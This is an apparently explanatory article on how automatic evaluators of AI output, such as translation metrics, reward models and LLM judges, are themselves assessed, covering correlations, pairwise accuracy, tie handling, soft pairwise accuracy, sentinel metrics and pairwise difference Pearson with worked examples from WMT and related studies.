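# How evaluators of AI output are themselves evaluated: correlation with human scores and accuracy on preference pairs

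## What evaluators are used for and the numbers used to judge them

An evaluator is an automatic system that scores or compares texts written by other automatic systems. Developers of translation software, chatbots and summarizers rely on them because human readers are slow and expensive. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Italian sentence that means "We don't speak Italian" and its faulty translation, "I don't speak Spanish!" The evaluator takes both as input and returns a score, here 25 out of 100.

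The literature uses several names for such systems. A metric measures output quality, often for one task only. BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a human translation of the same text. Many newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict human scores. A reward model also returns a score, which serves as the training signal for a language model. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to score an output or pick the better of two. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same task, but developers use metrics to find a model's weaknesses and reward models to change the model directly. Gehrmann sees breadth as the key difference, since metrics tend to be specialized while reward models tend to assess general abilities across many tasks.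 The categories can overlap. BLEURT, a neural metric, took part in a translation-metric competition in 2020, and researchers then tried it as a reward model. The separate names persist largely because two research communities developed with little contact.

Testing whether an evaluator's scores can be trusted is called meta-evaluation. Researchers collect human judgments on a set of outputs, run the evaluator on the same outputs and compute how well the two agree. Metric developers do this in yearly competitions, above all at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and have traditionally reported correlations. Reward-model developers report accuracy, the share of cases in which the model scores the better answer higher. Under a condition given below, a correlation of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80% express the same level of agreement.

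### Four uses

A developer with two translation systems usually wants to know which is better on average. The evaluator scores both systems' outputs over a test set, and the averages give a ranking. WMT's organizers ranked systems this way in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), as a stopgap until the human evaluation was ready. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that use an evaluator to re-rank their candidate translations.

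Re-ranking is a second use of evaluators. In best-of-n selection, a system samples n outputs for one item (one prompt or one source text) and keeps the output with the highest evaluator score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a small example in which four candidate answers have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect evaluator picks the first. An evaluator that separates easy prompts from hard ones very well may still give all four answers the same score. The choice is then random, and the expected quality is about 0.74.

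In filtering, the evaluator scores each output separately, and outputs that meet a threshold are published or kept as training data. Because the same threshold applies to every item, scores must mean the same thing on every item, which best-of-n selection does not require. WMT (2026) introduced a filtering task in which participants label each translated segment (WMT's unit of text, now several sentences long) as error-free or not. The aim is to find translations that can be published with no further human work. Teams that enter with ordinary quality scores must name their own cut-off, according to the WMT (2026) instructions for score prediction. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on evaluators for filtering, counts a segment as error-free in its development data if the human score is at least 85 and annotators marked no error.

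The fourth use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy, which is the language model under training, writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model scores two answers r1 and r2, the modelled probability that the first is better is exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)), and training adjusts the scores to make the labelled choices as probable as possible. This probability depends only on the difference r1 − r2, so adding 50 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. The training data therefore do not determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt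 means the same as a score of 3 on another.

### How people label the outputs

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), expert annotators mark every error in a translation and give each one a category and a severity, which a formula converts into a score. At WMT (2025), each minor error lowered the score by 1 point (0.1 if it was only punctuation) and each major error lowered it by 5, so a segment with six major errors scored −30. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark minor and major errors without categories, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 while looking at their marks. For its 2026 edition, WMT chose a contrastive variant in which the annotator sees three systems' translations of the same text together. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which presents this protocol, restricts the scores to steps of 5. Preference votes are simpler. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user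 types a request, reads answers from two anonymous systems and votes for one of them.

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced ESA to save money. They estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as giving it only a 0–100 score. Their comparison also shows how much human labels depend on the annotator. When two groups of professionals applied MQM to the same English–German translations, one marked 3.37 errors per segment and the other marked 0.53. The two groups still ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way.

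A preference vote is noisy because it usually records one user's reaction on one occasion, and it doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both poor. Reward-model benchmarks also store their labels as pairs, though the labels need not come from votes. Malik and colleagues mostly based theirs on correctness, for instance by using a program to check whether an answer followed an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u".

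### Pearson's r, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Pearson's correlation r measures how close two lists of scores come to a straight-line relation. Write h for the human scores and m for the evaluator's, and subtract each list's mean from its entries. Then

r = Σ(h − mean h)(m − mean m) / √( Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(m − mean m)² ).

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1. It depends on the sizes of the differences between scores, which makes it informative about scale but also vulnerable to outliers. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added a single outlier to a noisy set of scores and got an r of 0.99, while the rank-based measure described next was 0.82.

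Kendall's tau ignores sizes and counts pairs. A pair is concordant if humans and evaluator put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the human order, C / (C + D). The discordant share is then 1 − accuracy, so

tau = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1.

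Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, derive the same identity and note that the 2021 work usually credited with pairwise accuracy did not mention Kendall's tau, although WMT was already using it. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, which corresponds to a tau of 0, and an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

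Converting tau to a number of pairs makes published results easier to interpret. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges compare nine chatbots and checked the resulting rankings against one based on Chatbot Arena votes. Two judges reached a tau of 0.889 and two reached 0.667. The gap looks wide, but it is a difference of four pairs. Of the 36 pairs that nine chatbots make, the first two judges put 34 in the same order as the human votes, and the second two put 30.

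Even if the formulas are interchangeable, the two traditions differ over which pairs to count, how to treat ties, whether a large gap should weigh more than a small one, and where the outputs come from. The choice of pairs can reverse the verdict on an evaluator.

### Pooled and within-item comparison

Suppose humans score three outputs for item A and three for item B, and two evaluators, X and Y, score the same six outputs.

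| | Item A, outputs 1, 2, 3 | Item B, outputs 1, 2, 3 | Pooled Pearson | Within-item pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90, 80, 70 | 40, 30, 20 | | |
| Evaluator X | 70, 80, 90 | 20, 30, 40 | 0.81 | 0 of 6 |
| Evaluator Y | 40, 30, 20 | 90, 80, 70 | −0.81 | 6 of 6 |

A pooled comparison puts all six outputs in one list, while a within-item comparison compares outputs only with others for the same item. X is a respectable evaluator and Y is worse than useless under the pooled comparison, but the within-item comparison reverses the result.

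All three lists have a mean of 55. Each human score is the sum of an item average (80 for A, 30 for B) and a deviation (10, 0 or −10). The squared distances of the human scores from 55 add up to 4,150, of which 3,750 comes from the gap between the two item averages and only 400 from differences within items. X reproduces the item averages exactly and reverses every deviation, so its Pearson correlation with the human scores is (3,750 − 400) / 4,150 = 0.81. Y reverses the averages and reproduces the deviations, so its correlation is −0.81. Using a different coefficient would not help much. Of the 15 pairs in the pool, nine cross items. X gets those nine right and the other six wrong, for an accuracy of 60% and a tau of 0.2, while Y gets 40% and −0.2.

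X would work for coarse filtering but not for finer filtering. With a threshold of 50, it keeps all of item A's outputs and drops all of item B's, as the human scores would. With a threshold of 75, it drops the output that humans rated 90 and keeps the one they rated 70.

Y is the better evaluator for best-of-n selection because it picks the outputs that humans scored 90 and 40, while X picks the worst ones, which they scored 70 and 20. Y is probably better for training too, since the policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, but the case for this is weaker. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every within-item pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n selection, but can still train a policy less well than a less accurate one.

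Ranking systems is the less obvious case. If outputs 1, 2 and 3 always come from systems 1, 2 and 3 respectively, the systems' average human scores are 65, 55 and 45. Y's averages are the same, but X's are 45, 55 and 65, the exact reverse. When every system answers the same items, item difficulty does not affect the ranking, which depends only on the differences within items. Pooled measures can be appropriate for comparing models across many prompts, as Landesberg allows, but X shows that a high pooled correlation does not guarantee a correct ranking.

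In real data, most pooled pairs compare outputs for different items. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues count about 18,000 translations, which form about 120,000 pairs within items. Pooling the translations produces more than 160 million pairs, so fewer than one in a thousand compares two translations of the same source. MQM scores also depend on segment length, because they sum penalty points. Kocmi and colleagues note that a segment with two major errors scores −10, while one containing the same text twice scores −20. An evaluator can therefore do better in a pooled comparison by detecting which segments are long.

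Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested how well an evaluator can do using only such cues. They trained a neural network on past human scores but showed it only the source text, not the translation, so it could learn only which sources tend to be translated badly. On WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, ranked by pooled Pearson correlation, it came fourth, ahead of well-established metrics such as COMET. When the researchers computed correlations separately for each source segment and averaged them, it fell to the bottom, because it gives every translation of a source the same score. GEMBA-MQM, a prompted GPT-4 judge not trained on human translation scores, rose from seventh to joint first. The researchers suspect that the leading trained metrics owe part of their pooled standing to the same cues. The change in rank is consistent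 with that suspicion but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Landesberg found a milder version of this problem outside translation. GPT-5, as a judge, scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The pooled Pearson correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but it fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Perfect selection would have improved on a random pick, and picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of that improvement. Some of the shortfall came from ties, because the judge used only about 20 distinct score values. Landesberg took the reference scores as given from the dataset, so any errors in them affect the exact percentages.

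WMT has changed its approach to pooling scores across segments more than once. Its early human judgments ranked up to five translations of one sentence, so only translations of the same sentence could be compared. Scores on a fixed scale made pooling possible, and the organizers pooled in 2021, tried several groupings in 2022 and pooled again for the 2023 segment-level Pearson correlation. The 2025 rules compute segment-level agreement for each source segment and then average. This largely matches the practice of reward-model benchmarks, which have mostly compared answers to the same prompt from the start because their labels are collected that way.

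### Ties, gaps and the origin of the outputs

The two traditions differ more in how they handle ties. In the 2022 English–German data, 53% of within-item pairs have equal MQM scores, mostly because neither translation contains an error. Evaluators with finely graded scores almost never produce ties, while LLM judges that use only a few score values produce them constantly. When there are ties, tau no longer converts simply to accuracy, and the result depends on whether ties are counted as right, counted as wrong or left out. Translation researchers now give evaluators credit for correctly predicting ties and use tie calibration, which chooses a score gap below which two evaluator scores count as equal. Preference datasets mostly exclude ties beforehand. A chosen–rejected pair has a winner by construction, and Han and Kim dropped all votes in which the user had declared a tie or called both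 answers bad. This makes accuracy simpler to calculate, but it leaves untested whether an evaluator can recognize two equally good answers. To test this, Malik and colleagues added a set of questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

Plain pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the difference between two scores, so reversing scores of 90 and 89 counts the same as reversing 90 and 20. Pearson's r distinguishes the two cases but is sensitive to outliers. To judge how well evaluators rank systems, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) since 2024. For each pair of systems, SPA compares the confidence in their ranking based on human scores with the confidence based on the evaluator's scores.

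The source of the outputs affects how hard the pairs are to judge. WMT's 2025 data contain translations from around 20 systems per language pair. Malik and colleagues took answers from 20 models, some of which were told to insert subtle factual errors. But in best-of-n selection and in training, all candidates for an item usually come from one policy and resemble one another, so accuracy measured on a benchmark may not carry over. When Landesberg had the GPT-5 judge compare answers two at a time, its accuracy was 66% on pairs with similar reference scores and 94% on pairs with scores far apart. The same judge could therefore have almost any accuracy between those figures, depending on the pairs in the benchmark.

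### Right about the systems, wrong about the outputs

An evaluator can be good at ranking systems but bad at judging individual outputs, or the reverse, even when it only compares outputs for the same item. Suppose humans compare two systems on five items and prefer system 1 on items 1 to 3 and system 2 on items 4 and 5, always by 10 points. An evaluator also scores the systems 10 points apart on each item, but on some items it gives the higher score to the system that humans scored lower.

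| Item | Human score, system 1 minus system 2 | Evaluator score, system 1 minus system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −10 |
| 2 | +10 | −10 |
| 3 | +10 | +10 |
| 4 | −10 | +10 |
| 5 | −10 | +10 |
| Average | +2 | +2 |

At the system level, which compares the systems' averages over all the items, the evaluator correctly identifies the better system and gets the 2-point margin exactly right. At the segment level, which compares individual outputs, it orders one pair in five correctly (a tau of −0.6), so someone who used it to choose between the two outputs on each item would pick the worse one four times out of five.

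An evaluator can also be right about most items and still rank the systems wrongly. Suppose a second evaluator agrees with the humans on items 2 to 5 and errs only on item 1. It is right about four of the five items, but it prefers system 2 on three items and system 1 on two. The systems are so close that this one error reverses their ranking.

An evaluator can misjudge many individual items and still rank systems correctly, as long as its errors offset one another when averaged. This is roughly what happened with BLEU for years. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites BLEU's correlations with human scores for translation into English at WMT 2018, which were above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 at the segment level. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the study that applied MQM to machine translation on a large scale,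 also reports much lower correlations for segments than for systems. System-level correlations are computed from a dozen or so averages, and segment-level correlations from thousands of single scores. Averaging also removes noise from the human scores, so a low segment-level correlation partly reflects noise in the human annotations.

Han and Kim observed both outcomes. They measured agreement on single comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the users' votes but a tau of 0.889 on the ranking of systems. The votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems, and Flash-Lite picked that winner in 22 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17. It reached a statistically significant preference on 14 of the 23 pairs, and half of those preferences were wrong.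 On 16 of the 23 pairs, it did not settle on the human winner at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Collecting more verdicts averages out scattered errors, but it makes a consistent preference for the wrong system look more certain.

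## How translation researchers corrected their agreement measures

WMT's organizers have tested metrics against human scores since 2007. They have changed the formula for agreement several times, mostly because someone showed that a poor metric could do well under the old one. Until 2013 they ranked the translation systems by human score and by metric score, then correlated the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). Swapping two neighbours in the ranking counts the same under this method whether they are almost equal or far apart in quality. Thompson and colleagues, who trace this history, say this is why WMT switched to Pearson's r in 2014. It remained the official system-level measure through 2020.

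### Outlying systems

At WMT 2019, the leading metrics reached system-level correlations of about 0.9 with human scores. The organizers then dropped the weakest systems one at a time. The correlation fell in seven of 18 language pairs, and was near zero or negative when four systems were left. This made it look as if metrics stopped working on strong systems.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found a simpler explanation, that r can mostly reflect chance when it is computed on a few systems very close in quality. They moved a fixed-size window along the quality ranking and computed r at each step. For German–English, with a window of four systems, BLEU had a correlation of 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups differ by only one system. Wider windows gave steadier results, with no consistent trend from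 weak systems to strong ones.

A different problem with the high correlations for the full sets was that a single very bad system could produce them. Suppose humans score four good systems 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric scores them 71, 73, 70 and 72. Pearson's r is exactly 0. Adding a broken fifth system that humans score 40 and the metric scores 30 raises r to 0.996, although the metric's scores for the four good systems are still uncorrelated with the human scores.

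Mathur and colleagues found real cases nearly as extreme in the WMT 2019 data.

| Language pair | Metric | Pearson's r, all systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The English–German comparison included 22 translation systems, two of which were outliers. Without those two, the scores from YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with its source, did not correlate with the human scores. BLEU had seemed almost as good as ESIM, a trained neural metric, but was clearly worse without the outliers.

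To identify outliers, the researchers used the median, because a mean and standard deviation shift with the very outliers they are supposed to expose. For a system with human score s, they computed

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and discarded the system if z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. They applied the rule only to human scores. If a metric gives one system an absurd score, that is evidence against the metric and should stay in the data. Even so, the rule can remove such evidence by accident. In Gujarati–English most metrics overrated one outlying system, and discarding it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

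Translation researchers also studied how well metrics compare two systems, which is mostly how people use them in practice. The WMT 2019 data contained 1,362 pairs of systems. Among the pairs whose BLEU scores differed by 3 to 5 points, humans found no significant difference in about a quarter. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 or 2 BLEU points.

### Counting pairs of systems

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) tested metrics on comparisons between two systems. Its Microsoft data contained 2.3 million human ratings of single sentences, covering 4,380 systems and 232 translation directions, while WMT's yearly tests covered about 170 systems. In each campaign, every system translated the same sentences, usually about 500, and bilingual annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100. A campaign usually compared two to four systems, and together the campaigns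 yielded 3,344 pairs of systems.

A metric's scale can differ from one language pair to another, so the researchers could not correlate the sizes of score gaps across the whole collection. They kept only the direction of each gap:

accuracy = (system pairs where metric and human differences have the same sign) / (all system pairs).

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a significant human difference (p < 0.05) | 541 pairs with p between 0.05 and 0.001 |
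|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| COMET-src | 83.2% | 95.3% | 89.1% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 74.3% |

COMET-src, a version of COMET that needs no human reference translation, did almost as well as COMET. The last column leaves out both near-ties and lopsided pairs. On these harder pairs, the gap between COMET and BLEU grows from 9 points to 16, so including the easy pairs made the difference look smaller. Kocmi and colleagues conclude from this column that outliers do not affect accuracy, because they find that the order of the metrics stays the same. The order does stay the same for the top six of their 12 metrics, but Prism-src, which also uses no reference, rises from eleventh to seventh.

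Pairwise accuracy limits the effect of an outlier but doesn't remove it. In the example with five systems, the metric correctly orders three of the six pairs among the good systems, which is 50%. The broken system adds four easy pairs and raises the accuracy to 70%. That still overstates how well the metric ranks the good systems, but much less than a correlation of 0.996 does.

Accuracy also depends on how the pairs were selected. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions of their systems deserved a human evaluation. On 161 pairs of an old and a new Microsoft system, BLEU had the highest accuracy of any metric, 99.4%. On 246 pairs of a Microsoft system and an outside one, its accuracy was 90.7%, against 98.4% for COMET. The likely reason is that new versions with a lower BLEU score never reached the annotators, so the Microsoft pairs included few cases that BLEU could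 get wrong. The researchers call this indirect evidence. Pairs that pass a BLEU filter might be easy for every metric, and nobody had scored the rejected versions.

When Kocmi and colleagues counted only the pairs on which a metric found a statistically significant difference, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. Many errors had come from gaps too small to be statistically significant. But humans did find a significant difference in 17.3% of the pairs for which COMET found none, so discarding small gaps also discards some differences that humans can detect.

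### Soft pairwise accuracy

WMT adopted pairwise accuracy for systems in 2021. Thompson and colleagues point out that this brought back the fault WMT had tried to fix in 2014. The measure was also coarse. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so accuracy can take only 92 values, and useful metrics fall in a narrow part of that range. On the English–German data for 2022, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct accuracies among them, and five metrics had the same one.

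Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each pair with a comparison of p-values. To get the evaluator's p-value for systems 1 and 2, take its scores for both systems on every segment and flip a coin for each segment to decide whether the two scores change places. Then recompute the difference between the systems' averages. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 is strong evidence that system 1 is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence for system 2, and 0.5 means that the scores do not separate them. The human p-value comes from the same procedure applied to the human scores. Then

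SPA = the average, over all system pairs, of 1 − |human p-value − evaluator p-value|.

| Human p-value | Evaluator p-value | Credit under plain accuracy | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.54 |

In the first three rows, humans clearly prefer system 1. Evaluator results of 0.45 and 0.55 both indicate practically no difference between the systems, yet plain accuracy gives one full credit and the other none. In the last two rows, humans see practically no difference. The evaluator at 0.02 leans the same way as the humans but loses nearly half its credit because its result shows strong evidence of a difference where theirs shows none.

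Thompson and colleagues compared the two measures on six datasets from WMT 2022 and 2023. Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so they compared how stable each measure's ranking was and how well it distinguished between metrics. The ranking changed less under SPA when they removed some of the translation systems. SPA also gave every distinct metric its own value and yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics on average. Outlier systems have little effect on SPA because it uses p-values, which stay between 0 and 1 however bad a system is.

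A small gap between two systems that recurs on nearly every segment and a very large gap both give p-values near 0, so a p-value doesn't measure how much better one system is. The human p-value also depends on how many segments people have annotated. With too few, it can stay near 0.5 even when the systems really differ, and an evaluator that correctly detects the difference then loses credit.

Results under SPA still depend on which translation systems take part, as Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue. They divide the errors that MQM annotators mark into failures of adequacy, where the translation does not convey the source's meaning, and failures of fluency, where it is ungrammatical or unnatural. If the systems in the pool differ mostly in adequacy, the human ranking follows adequacy, and metrics sensitive to adequacy come out on top. The researchers express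 the balance as

β = variance of adequacy scores / (variance of adequacy scores + variance of fluency scores),

computed over the systems' average scores. With variances of 9 and 1, β is 0.9. WMT's pools differ considerably in this respect from year to year and between language pairs, so a metric can gain or lose rank without any change in the metric.

Their remedy gives each system a weight, and each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. An algorithm finds the weights closest to equal that produce a chosen β, which must lie between the lowest and highest β of any two systems in the pool. No value of β is correct. The systems at WMT are a small, filtered sample of those in the world, and nobody knows the real balance among them all, so Shayegh and Kazemi leave the choice to the user. Someone picking a metric for medical texts might well want a high β.

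### Ties between translations

For years, WMT used Kendall's tau to measure agreement at the segment level, but ties caused problems. Deutsch and colleagues count four versions of tau in WMT's tests between 2010 and 2022, each of which handled ties differently. None gave a metric credit for scoring two translations equally when humans had also scored them equally.

| | Scores of the six translations | Pairs judged correctly, ties included | Tau as in 2021–22 | Tau as in 2010–12 and 2017–20 |
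|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 14 of 15 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 of 15 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Metric 2 gives different scores to four translations that the humans found equally good. One version of tau rates it almost the same as the much better metric 1, and the other gives it a perfect score.

Real rankings varied just as much. In the 2022 English–German data, the prompted judge GEMBA-GPT-4 came first of 18 under one version of tau and fifteenth under the other. Ties could also inflate a metric's average correlation. If a metric gives all translations of a source the same score, tau is undefined for that source, and the organizers' software left it out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of Metric-X, a leading trained metric, to a few widely spaced values, close scores became ties, the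 hardest sources dropped out, and the correlation rose sharply.

They proposed a plain accuracy that includes ties. Write C for the pairs that humans and metric put in the same order, D for those in opposite orders, T_h for pairs that only the humans tie, T_m for pairs that only the metric ties, and T_hm for pairs that both tie. Then

accuracy = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm).

The denominator is the total number of pairs. This formula alone would be unfair to metrics with finely graded scores. If humans give both translations the same score in four of ten pairs, a metric that never gives two translations the same score can get at most six pairs right.

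Tie calibration handles this by treating two metric scores as equal when they differ by no more than a threshold ε. Suppose humans score five translations of one source 0, 0, 0, −5 and −5, and a metric scores them 0.92, 0.90, 0.87, 0.70 and 0.66. Humans tie four of the ten pairs. With no threshold, the metric misses those ties but ranks the other six pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. With ε = 0.05, it ties the same four pairs as the humans, and its accuracy is 100%. With ε = 0.18, it also wrongly ties the third and fourth translations, and its accuracy drops to 90%. The algorithm tries every score gap in the data as ε and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. It chooses a separate threshold for each metric, on that metric's own scale. On the 2022 English–German data, the best threshold was 0.04 for Metric-X and 4 points for GEMBA-GPT-4.

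A metric that gives every translation the same score ties every pair, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that humans tied. On the English–German data, that baseline was 53.4%, and the best metric reached only 60.5%. Readers used to a 50% baseline can easily misread that result.

One objection to this method is that it chooses the threshold on the test data. Deutsch and colleagues also tried choosing it on the 2021 data and applying it to the 2022 data. For the metric BLEURT-20 on English–German, this changed the accuracy by about 2% in relative terms. On Chinese–English, the threshold did not generalize to 2022, probably because human raters scored 23% of pairs as ties in 2021 and 41% in 2022. The researchers defend using the test data on the grounds that every metric gets the same treatment.

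Perrella and colleagues showed that the same treatment helps some metrics more than others. They added random noise to the whole-number scores of GEMBA-MQM, keeping it too small to reverse any two different scores. The noise carries no information about quality, so a fair test should not reward it. But on Chinese–English data with few human ties, the noisy copy clearly beat the original. When humans rarely tie, nearly all of GEMBA-MQM's many ties are errors, and breaking them at random makes about half of them right. When humans tie often, a threshold slightly larger than the noise restores the original ties. The threshold can therefore be set to keep or break these ties in the noisy copy, depending on the test set, but no threshold can break them in the original. In an extreme case, with all human ties removed, the copy would have ranked second and GEMBA-MQM second to last.

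Choosing the threshold on separate data does not solve this either. Perrella and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data to choose it and varied the share of ties in that fifth. The ranking of metrics became unstable, and metrics with finely graded scores ranked lower when the share of ties was far from that in the test data. WMT still kept tie-calibrated accuracy within items as its main segment-level measure in 2025, alongside SPA for systems. Lavie and colleagues report that large language models did well on the system-level measure that year, while older reference-based metrics led on the segment-level one.

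### Sentinel metrics

The noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM is one of several "sentinel" metrics that Perrella and colleagues built to expose faults in the test. Three others, including the source-only network described earlier, share a design and were trained on WMT's human scores for 2017 to 2022. The second of these takes only the translation as input, so its scores can reflect how well the text reads but not whether it is faithful to the source. The third takes only the human reference and, like the source-only network, has no access to the translation it scores.

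| Metric (WMT 2023, Chinese–English) | Rank by pooled Pearson | Rank by within-item Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 14 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

Metrics that do not differ significantly share a rank, so ranks go up to 24 in the pooled comparison but only to 14 within items. The problem also affected the official results. In the overall WMT 2023 segment-level ranking, which averaged six tests, the translation-only sentinel would have placed tenth of 33, ahead of COMET and BLEURT-20.

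Some evidence suggests that the best trained metrics take the same shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the top metrics of 2023, had a pooled correlation of 0.650 with the human scores and 0.750 with the source-only sentinel. This is not conclusive, because the metric and the sentinel are similar neural networks trained on largely the same data and would resemble each other anyway. More direct evidence is that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, while annotators rated many of those translations perfect or nearly so. Even so, marking down long translations raises a metric's correlation with human scores in a pooled comparison.

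Within-item comparison also explained an anomaly in the WMT 2023 results. The organizers had noticed that a metric called prismSrc correlated moderately with human scores on segments but negatively on systems. When Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same source, prismSrc fell to rank 13 of 14. It had evidently been better at recognizing difficult sources than good translations.

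Grouping by source only partly fixes the problem, because it removes only the effects of what all translations of a source share. That is enough to remove the advantage of the source-only and reference-only sentinels. The translation-only sentinel can still use differences in wording, and it still ties with BLEU when translations of the same source are compared. Some of this performance is deserved, since clumsy grammar is a real fault that annotators mark. But the comparison cannot distinguish detecting such faults from relying on cues that merely accompany quality, if those cues vary between translations.

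Filtering requires scores that are comparable across sources, but within-item measures do not test for this. Perrella and colleagues still recommend grouping by source, but acknowledge that only the pooled comparison tests quality in absolute terms.

### Putting the size of differences back

By 2024 WMT's segment-level measure compared the right translations and handled ties, but it ignored how far apart two translations' scores were. The older alternative was to compute Pearson's r separately for each source and average the results. This accounts for the size of the differences within a source, but each r is calculated from perhaps 12 to 26 scores. If all translations of a source are perfect except one with a trivial error, that translation's score becomes an extreme outlier in the small set.

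Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, start from an identity. Pearson's r between two lists of scores equals Pearson's r between their lists of pairwise differences. If each difference appears in both directions, as x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, the differences average zero. Their variance is twice that of the original scores, and so is their covariance with the other list's differences relative to the original covariance, so the factor of two cancels. A pooled Pearson correlation is therefore already a correlation of differences, most of them between translations of different sources. Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) deletes those and keeps the rest in one long list. With d_h for a human score difference and d_m for the metric's difference on the same pair,

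PDP = Σ d_h d_m / √( Σ d_h² × Σ d_m² ),

where the sums run over all pairs of translations of the same source. If every source has the same number of translations, the result is the same as subtracting each source's average from its scores and then pooling. That is how Landesberg arrived at 0.27 for the GPT-5 judge.

A small example shows how PDP differs from its rivals.

| | Source A, three translations | Source B, three translations |
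|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0, 0, −1 | 0, −5, −25 |
| Metric | −1, 0, 0 | 0, −5, −25 |

The metric assigns a minor error to the wrong translation of source A but scores the serious errors in the translations of source B exactly right. Its correlation is −0.5 on A and 1 on B, for an average of 0.25. Its tie-calibrated accuracy is 67%, or four of six pairs. Its PDP is 0.997, because the one-point differences on A have little effect compared with the differences of 5, 20 and 25 on B.

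The WMT 2024 data for English–German show the same effect. Dilanni and Deutsch built an ideal detector for each category of MQM error, which scores translations using only the errors that annotators marked in that category. Annotators marked 1,884 punctuation errors, with an average penalty of 0.14 points, and 39 outputs that were not translations, at 25 points each. The punctuation detector came third among the categories under tie-calibrated accuracy, while the non-translation detector scored 43.1%, barely above the 42.9% for a detector that ties every pair. The non-translation detector came second under PDP, with 0.459, and the punctuation detector scored 0.038. Over all categories, the detectors' PDP had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the average penalty per error, compared with 0.30 for accuracy, which followed the number of errors more closely.

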